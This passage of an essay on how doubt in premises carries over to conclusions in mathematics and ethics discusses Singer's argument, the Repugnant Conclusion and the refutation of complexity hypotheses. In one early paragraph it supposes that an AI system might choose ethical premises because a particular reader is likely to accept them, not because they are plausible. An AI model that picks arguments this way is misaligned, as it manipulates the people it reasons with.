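A better reply is that the disputed axioms rarely matter. Most undergraduate mathematics needs nothing stronger than the modest system ACA₀. Kurt Gödel's work implies that if set theorists can prove a statement about whole numbers with the axiom of choice, they can also prove it without it. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this kind, so doubts about choice would be no reason to doubt a proof of it. But in ethics, interesting conclusions usually depend on the premises that people dispute. The claim about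 torture implies almost nothing that people didn't already believe.

Clarke-Doane thinks mathematics and ethics differ in another way. A pluralist about mathematics can say that set theory with the axiom of choice describes one kind of structure and set theory without it describes another, just as different geometries describe different spaces. Many set theorists disagree and think there is one true universe of sets. But if pluralism is right, nothing is left to settle once people know what follows from each set of axioms. In ethics, people still have to decide how to act. Someone who learns that Singer's principle requires them to give, but that a rival principle doesn't, must still choose whether to buy the coat.

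If Clarke-Doane is right, premises are a weak point in mathematics too, but mathematicians can often accept this and state their results as conditional on the premises. Mathematical premises are also much less open to selection by an AI system. The standard axioms predate any AI system's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean's axiom report will list any new axiom that a system adds to get a proof. Ethics has no standard list of premises, so a reader can't tell whether a system chose a premise because it is plausible or because this reader was likely to accept it.

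## How far should belief in the premises carry the conclusion?

Even a careful reader is rarely certain of a disputed premise. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure of each of the eight premises in a checked argument. (Eight is about the average for the reconstructions by Ryu and colleagues.) The argument then guarantees only 60 percent confidence in the conclusion, not 95 percent.

### Adding up the doubts

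Let the doubt about a claim be the probability that it is false. If premises P₁, …, Pₙ entail a conclusion C, then C can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So, writing *u* for doubt,

*u*(C) ≤ *u*(P₁) + … + *u*(Pₙ).

If a valid argument has eight premises and each has a 5 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 40 percent, so the conclusion is at least 60 percent probable. It could be that low if no two premises are ever false together. In 100 equally likely situations, each premise would then be false in a different five, and the conclusion could be false in all 40 of those situations. If the premises are independent, the probability that they are all true is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent. If all eight are false in the same five situations,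 the conclusion is at least 95 percent probable.

These figures are minimums, because a conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For instance, even if Singer's strong principle is wrong, people might still have to give up the coat because the weak one might be right.

In 1961, Henry Kyburg described a case in which the conclusion's probability is as low as the rule allows. A lottery has 1,000 tickets, and exactly one will win. For each ticket, the claim that it will lose is 99.9 percent probable. Together these claims entail that all the tickets will lose, which is certainly false. So someone can have excellent reasons for accepting each premise of a valid argument and still be right to reject its conclusion. This limits the proposal's third claim, that accepting the premises should lead people to accept the conclusion. With 14 premises at 95 percent each, the rule guarantees only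 that the conclusion is at least 30 percent probable.

A general principle counts as one premise, however often the argument applies it. The argument for the Repugnant Conclusion repeatedly applies the principle about adding lives worth living, but doubt about the principle is added to the sum only once. This helps less than it seems to, because someone who is 99.9 percent sure of each application may be in the same position as the ticket holder, with no good reason to be 95 percent sure of the principle.

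Doubt about the formalisation adds to doubt about the premises. If there is a 10 percent chance that the checked formulas don't mean what the reader accepted, the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability falls from 60 to 50 percent.

### Only the premises that the conclusion needs

Ernest Adams and Howard Levine refined the rule in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975). Under their rule, a premise that plays no part in supporting the conclusion adds no doubt to it. If two of the eight premises play no part, like the one about the morning-after pill that GAAR's solver deleted, only six premises contribute their 5 percent doubt. The conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability then rises to 70 percent, or to about 74 percent if the premises are independent.

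Other premises are useful without being indispensable, because a conclusion can have several minimal premise sets. Adams and Levine therefore give each premise a weight. Consider the groups of premises whose removal would leave the conclusion unsupported, and ignore any group that contains a superfluous member. If the smallest such group containing a premise has *k* members, the premise has weight 1/*k*. A premise that belongs to no such group has weight 0. The refined rule is

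*u*(C) ≤ *w*₁*u*(P₁) + … + *w*ₙ*u*(Pₙ).

To prove this, suppose C is false. Then the true premises can't entail it, so the false ones must include one of these groups. If the group has *k* members, each has a weight of at least 1/*k*, so the weights of the false premises add up to at least 1. The right-hand side is the average total weight of the false premises over all possible situations. Since this total is at least 1 whenever C is false, the average is at least the probability that C is false.

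For example, GAAR's reconstruction of the argument against mandatory vaccination has five premises about the policy's drawbacks and two about Dr Fauci, and each group entails the conclusion on its own. Suppose a reader gives 50 percent to the premise that we should reject the policy if Fauci opposes such measures, and 95 percent to each of the other six. The seven doubts add up to 80 percent, which guarantees the conclusion a probability of only 20 percent. But leaving the conclusion unsupported requires removing a premise from each group, so each doubt gets a weight of ½ and the guarantee rises to 60 percent. Ignoring the two premises about Fauci raises it to 75 percent, because the first five guarantee that much alone. A weak second argument can't make a conclusion less probable, but a reader who added up all seven doubts would think it had.

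A dependence audit shows which premises a conclusion needs. It can raise the minimum probability that the premises guarantee for the conclusion, though it doesn't make the conclusion itself any more probable.

An audit may also find that a weaker premise is enough. A weaker premise is at least as probable as the stronger one it replaces, but other premises may have to change with it. Here are some invented figures for the two versions of Singer's argument, applied to the coat:

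| Premise | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| The suffering is bad (weak version: very bad) | 99% | 98% |
| Giving the money would prevent some of it | 95% | 95% |
| The coat has no comparable moral importance (weak version: no moral significance) | 95% | 80% |
| Singer's principle | 70% | 90% |
| **Guaranteed probability of the conclusion** | **59%** | **63%** |

The principle gains 20 points, but the argument as a whole gains only 4, because the claim about the coat is now harder to accept.

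### From an unacceptable conclusion to a false premise

The inequality also sets a minimum for the total doubt about the premises. Suppose a reader accepts the figures for the strong version but finds the conclusion only 20 percent probable. These opinions are inconsistent, because the premises guarantee the conclusion a probability of at least 59 percent. The reader could become more confident of the conclusion, or could keep the 20 percent and the figures for the first three premises, whose doubts add up to 11 percent. In the second case, the doubt about Singer's principle must be at least 80 − 11 = 69 percent, so the principle's probability is at most 31 percent. Checking the inference shows that the reader must revise these probabilities by 39 points in total, but doesn't determine which ones to revise.

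In *Morality Isn't Logical*, Wei Dai thinks ethics differs from mathematics here. Once people have verified a proof in a consistent system, they needn't worry that somebody will prove the opposite. But people constantly make moral arguments that other moral arguments can reverse or call into question, though Dai doesn't claim this is true of every moral argument. Dai adds that, for all anyone knows, someone reasoning about fairness is just taking a random walk from one conclusion to the next.

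One commenter replied with a valid moral argument: every lie is prohibited, this act would be a lie, so this act is prohibited. Another objected that it would be better to lie to an al-Qaeda guard than to tell him America's nuclear launch codes. The first commenter agreed that a premise must be false in that case, but pointed out that arithmetic rests on axioms too. A third noted that validity is a low bar, because literary critics can write equally valid arguments about which novelists are "post-utopian".

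Dai's contrast survives these replies, but it concerns the premises. In any subject, two valid arguments for opposite conclusions can't both have only true premises, so the probabilities that each premise is false must add up to at least 100 percent. For someone who is 95 percent sure of each of four premises on each side, they add up to only 40 percent, so that person must doubt some premises more, by another 60 points in total. Mathematicians seldom face this problem because they mostly argue from the same axioms, whereas in ethics every new argument can bring its own premises.

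Another reply was that mathematics was once imprecise too. The Pythagoreans had no rigorous definition of a number and disagreed about whether irrational numbers exist, but later mathematicians still made the subject precise. Dai answered that the same might happen in ethics, but that nobody yet knows how to reason carefully about it and doing so may turn out to be impossible. In decision theory one can at least expect the right definition to be simple, whereas human values may well be complex.

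Another commenter compared moral reasoning to conjecturing that P ≠ NP. In the commenter's view, people are making uncertain guesses about something definite, and the order of the arguments matters only because people are biased. But the commenter conceded that hearing an argument might permanently change someone's moral intuitions, so they would no longer be talking about the same thing. Dai thought this quite likely. If it happens, the rule about doubts can't connect the person's belief in the premises before the argument with their belief in the conclusion after it.

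### Believing premises because of their consequences

John Rawls thought people should revise principles and conclusions in light of each other. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he starts from considered judgements, the ones people make when they are calm, well informed and have nothing to gain. People then look for principles that would yield these judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, people revise one or the other, and they continue until the principles and judgements all fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. He borrowed the idea from Nelson Goodman, who held that even the rules of logic are justified this way. In Goodman's account, people amend a rule if it leads to inferences they can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they won't amend.

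In this procedure, a conditional moral result identifies a set of conflicting opinions. People can then choose which to revise, but critics think this gives them too much freedom. Singer objected in 1974 that many of our particular moral judgements may be left over from discarded religions or from customs that once helped a group survive. If so, conflicting with them doesn't count against a principle. This explains why he expected readers to revise their opinion about the coat. Yet principles aren't obviously more reliable, since people judge them about as inconsistently as they judge cases.

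Mathematicians also reason from consequences back to premises, as Bertrand Russell argued in a 1907 talk, *The Regressive Method of Discovering the Premises of Mathematics*. Everyone is more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than of the logical principles from which Russell hoped to derive it, so the derivation can't be their reason for believing it. They believe the principles because 2 + 2 = 4 and other obvious truths follow from them, just as physicists believe a law of nature because its predictions come true.

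Russell had also seen a principle fail this test. Gottlob Frege had based arithmetic on an axiom that implied that every condition determines a collection. In 1902 Russell wrote to him about the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves. That collection would be a member of itself if and only if it wasn't, so Frege's axiom was false, although it had looked like a law of logic.

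A true consequence usually supports a premise less than a false one damages it. If a premise H entails C and someone becomes certain of C, the probability of H rises from P(H) to P(H)/P(C). For example, if H was 50 percent probable and C 80 percent, H rises to 62.5 percent. If C turns out to be false, H falls to zero. Certainty about C would make H certain only if there were also a reversal, meaning that C entails H given the base theory.

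Russell's account brings mathematics closer to ethics, but his test works better in mathematics, where people can confirm the simplest consequences by counting. People often disagree about the important consequences of a moral principle.

### The Repugnant Conclusion as a test

For decades, many philosophers took the Repugnant Conclusion as grounds for rejecting any theory that implied it. In the mere addition paradox, this meant keeping the judgement that A is better than B and looking for a mistake elsewhere. Stéphane Zuber and 28 co-authors, among them Broome and Greaves, opposed this practice in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2021). They don't all accept the Repugnant Conclusion, but they agree that implying it is not enough to make a theory inadequate, and that population ethics should not give one consideration undue attention.

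Their statement doesn't mention probabilities, but these help explain what is at stake. A theory can't be more probable than what it entails. Someone who gives the Repugnant Conclusion a probability of 1 percent can give total utilitarianism at most 1 percent, however attractive its other features are. If they give the Repugnant Conclusion 30 percent, they can give the theory up to 30 percent, so its other merits and faults matter more.

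The agreement of twenty-nine signatories shows that experts can stop treating a conclusion as decisive against its premises without any change in the theorems, though it doesn't prove anything about the value of populations. Arrhenius's theorem, for instance, still shows that his five conditions conflict. But people who no longer insist on avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion may be readier to give up one of the conditions that total utilitarianism violates.

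### Premises that turned out to be false

Sometimes a proof settles whether a premise is true, as happened in October 2026 with two hypotheses on which computer scientists had based many conditional results. The 3SUM problem is to find out whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to 0. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method has an exponent below 2. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of *n* points, and the APSP hypothesis was that no method has an exponent below 3.

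About two years earlier, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch had written notes on why people believed these hypotheses, which he published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, and Gasarch simply thought there weren't any. He wanted better evidence, such as a theorem that a fast method for 3SUM would give fast methods for a huge class of other problems. Many moral premises have the same kind of support, since they seem right and have survived many attacks.

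Both hypotheses were false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents methods that take about *n*^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and *n*^2.9995 for APSP, based on an algorithm that Claude discovered. The 3SUM hypothesis ruled out any exponent below 2, so even this small reduction refutes it. For a million numbers, the smaller exponent would save only about 1 percent of the steps, and enormous hidden constants make the method impractical.

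The conditional results themselves helped to refute the hypotheses. Computer scientists show that a problem is at least as hard as 3SUM by giving a reduction, which is a way to turn any fast method for that problem into a fast method for 3SUM. Researchers had reduced both 3SUM and APSP to a problem about triangles in networks, and took this as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Claude found a fast method for a version of the triangle problem, and the old reductions turned it into fast methods for 3SUM and APSP. As in Singer's case, a false consequence showed that a premise was false, but here an algorithm proved the consequence false, so the refutation didn't depend on anyone finding it unacceptable.

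What became of a conditional result depended on its direction. In this table, "hard" means that no method has a smaller exponent than the standard one:

| Known result | Example | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| If 3SUM is hard, the problem is hard | Finding three points on a line among *n* points in the plane | Nobody knows whether the problem is hard |
| If the problem is hard, 3SUM is hard | Given two lists of numbers, finding for every *k* the smallest sum of an entry from each whose positions add up to *k* | The problem is not hard |
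| The problem is hard if and only if 3SUM is | Finding out whether any three of *n* numbers are evenly spaced | The problem is not hard |

All three results are still true, but the first no longer gives any reason to think that the problem is hard. In the third case, the equivalence, which corresponds to a theorem with a reversal, carries the premise's failure over to the conclusion and supplies a faster method. Equivalences did the same for APSP. Vassilevska Williams and Williams had proved in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems* that either APSP and several other problems all have methods with an exponent below 3, or none do. Now they all do. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the outcome a great success for their field, because its reductions are useful whether or not the problems are hard.

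One can also replace a refuted premise with a weaker one. Gasarch suggests assuming that no method for 3SUM has an exponent below 1.5, which would imply the same limit for the problems he calls 3SUM-complete. He adds that this assumption could be used until AI finds a method with an exponent slightly below 1.5, such as 1.499999.

Related premises can also fail together. Someone who had given both hypotheses 95 percent and treated them as independent would have put the chance that both were false at 0.25 percent, but a single algorithm refuted both. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also gave reasons why refuting a hypothesis about another problem, the satisfiability of logical formulas, might require different techniques. Later that month OpenAI published an algorithm that refuted it, as Lance Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Fortnow notes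 that the hypothesis's implications may still be true. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) also refuted the corresponding hypotheses for five numbers, seven numbers and so on.

### A premise that turned out to be true

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had the opposite effect. Hundreds of results had assumed it, according to the mathematician Abhishek Saha, quoted in plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?* Those that assumed nothing else unproved now hold unconditionally.

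In *A consequence of the classical Lindelöf Hypothesis for the density of zeros*, Pintz (2026) proves a conditional result from the Lindelöf hypothesis, which limits how fast the Riemann zeta function grows and follows from the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem limits how many zeros certain relatives of the zeta function can have far from a central line. Pintz had previously proved such a limit without any hypothesis, but only for zeros whose real part is above 0.9. Assuming the Lindelöf hypothesis, the limit holds for all zeros whose real part is above 0.75.

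The theorem also covers weaker versions of its premise. If the limit on growth holds wherever the real part is at least *θ*, then the limit on zeros holds above (1 + *θ*)/2. Setting *θ* = 1/2 gives 3/4, and the weaker assumption *θ* = 7/8 gives 15/16. Few conditional moral results come with such a scale. One for Singer's principle would be useful, because readers could use it to find how much people have to give under each view of how much a sacrifice may matter.

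Some results needed more than the Riemann hypothesis itself. Gary Miller's fast test for prime numbers is always right if a generalised version holds. Alpöge's proof covers that version too, as *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains, so the test is now guaranteed to be right. Other theorems still depend on an unproved premise even with the Riemann hypothesis proved. *Landau's problems through ratios of L-functions* (2026) proves four conditional theorems about prime numbers, each of which assumes both some version of the hypothesis and a separate conjecture about averages of ratios, which remains in doubt.

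Even a proved premise may not exactly match the assumption in a formal result. *On the number of elite primes* (2026) has theorems checked in Lean that assume a standard estimate for how primes are distributed. The estimate follows from the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but the Lean files don't contain that deduction. Someone would have to formalise it before Lean could check a proof of the theorems from the hypothesis.

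### What could settle a moral premise?

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis from the standard axioms would settle it because mathematicians already accept those axioms. To settle a moral premise in the same way, someone would have to derive it from claims that nearly everybody accepts. Gewirth tried to do this, but his critics reject the step from goods to obligations.

Refuting a moral premise is easier, as Russell refuted Frege's axiom. The example with Ann, Bob and Cleo refutes the extension of the Pareto principle to different populations, at least for anyone who thinks that "better than" can't form a cycle, though someone could follow Temkin in doubting that assumption. An impossibility theorem with five conditions is less decisive, because it proves that at least one of them is false without identifying which.

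Evidence can settle the factual premises in a moral argument. If a trial showed that a relief programme saved nobody and eased no suffering, premise 2 of Singer's argument would be false for that programme, and people with very different moral views would have to admit it. It's hard to think of a comparable test for Singer's principle itself. Experiments on framing can give people reasons to put less trust in their reaction to the drowning child, but an unreliable reaction may still be correct.

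If people give up a moral premise, the consequences depend on the direction of the results, as they did for 3SUM. Someone who accepts the base theory of McCarthy and colleagues but gives up independence has to give up the strong Pareto principle as well. Singer's argument runs in only one direction, so a reader who rejects his strong principle still has to find out whether it is wrong to buy the coat.
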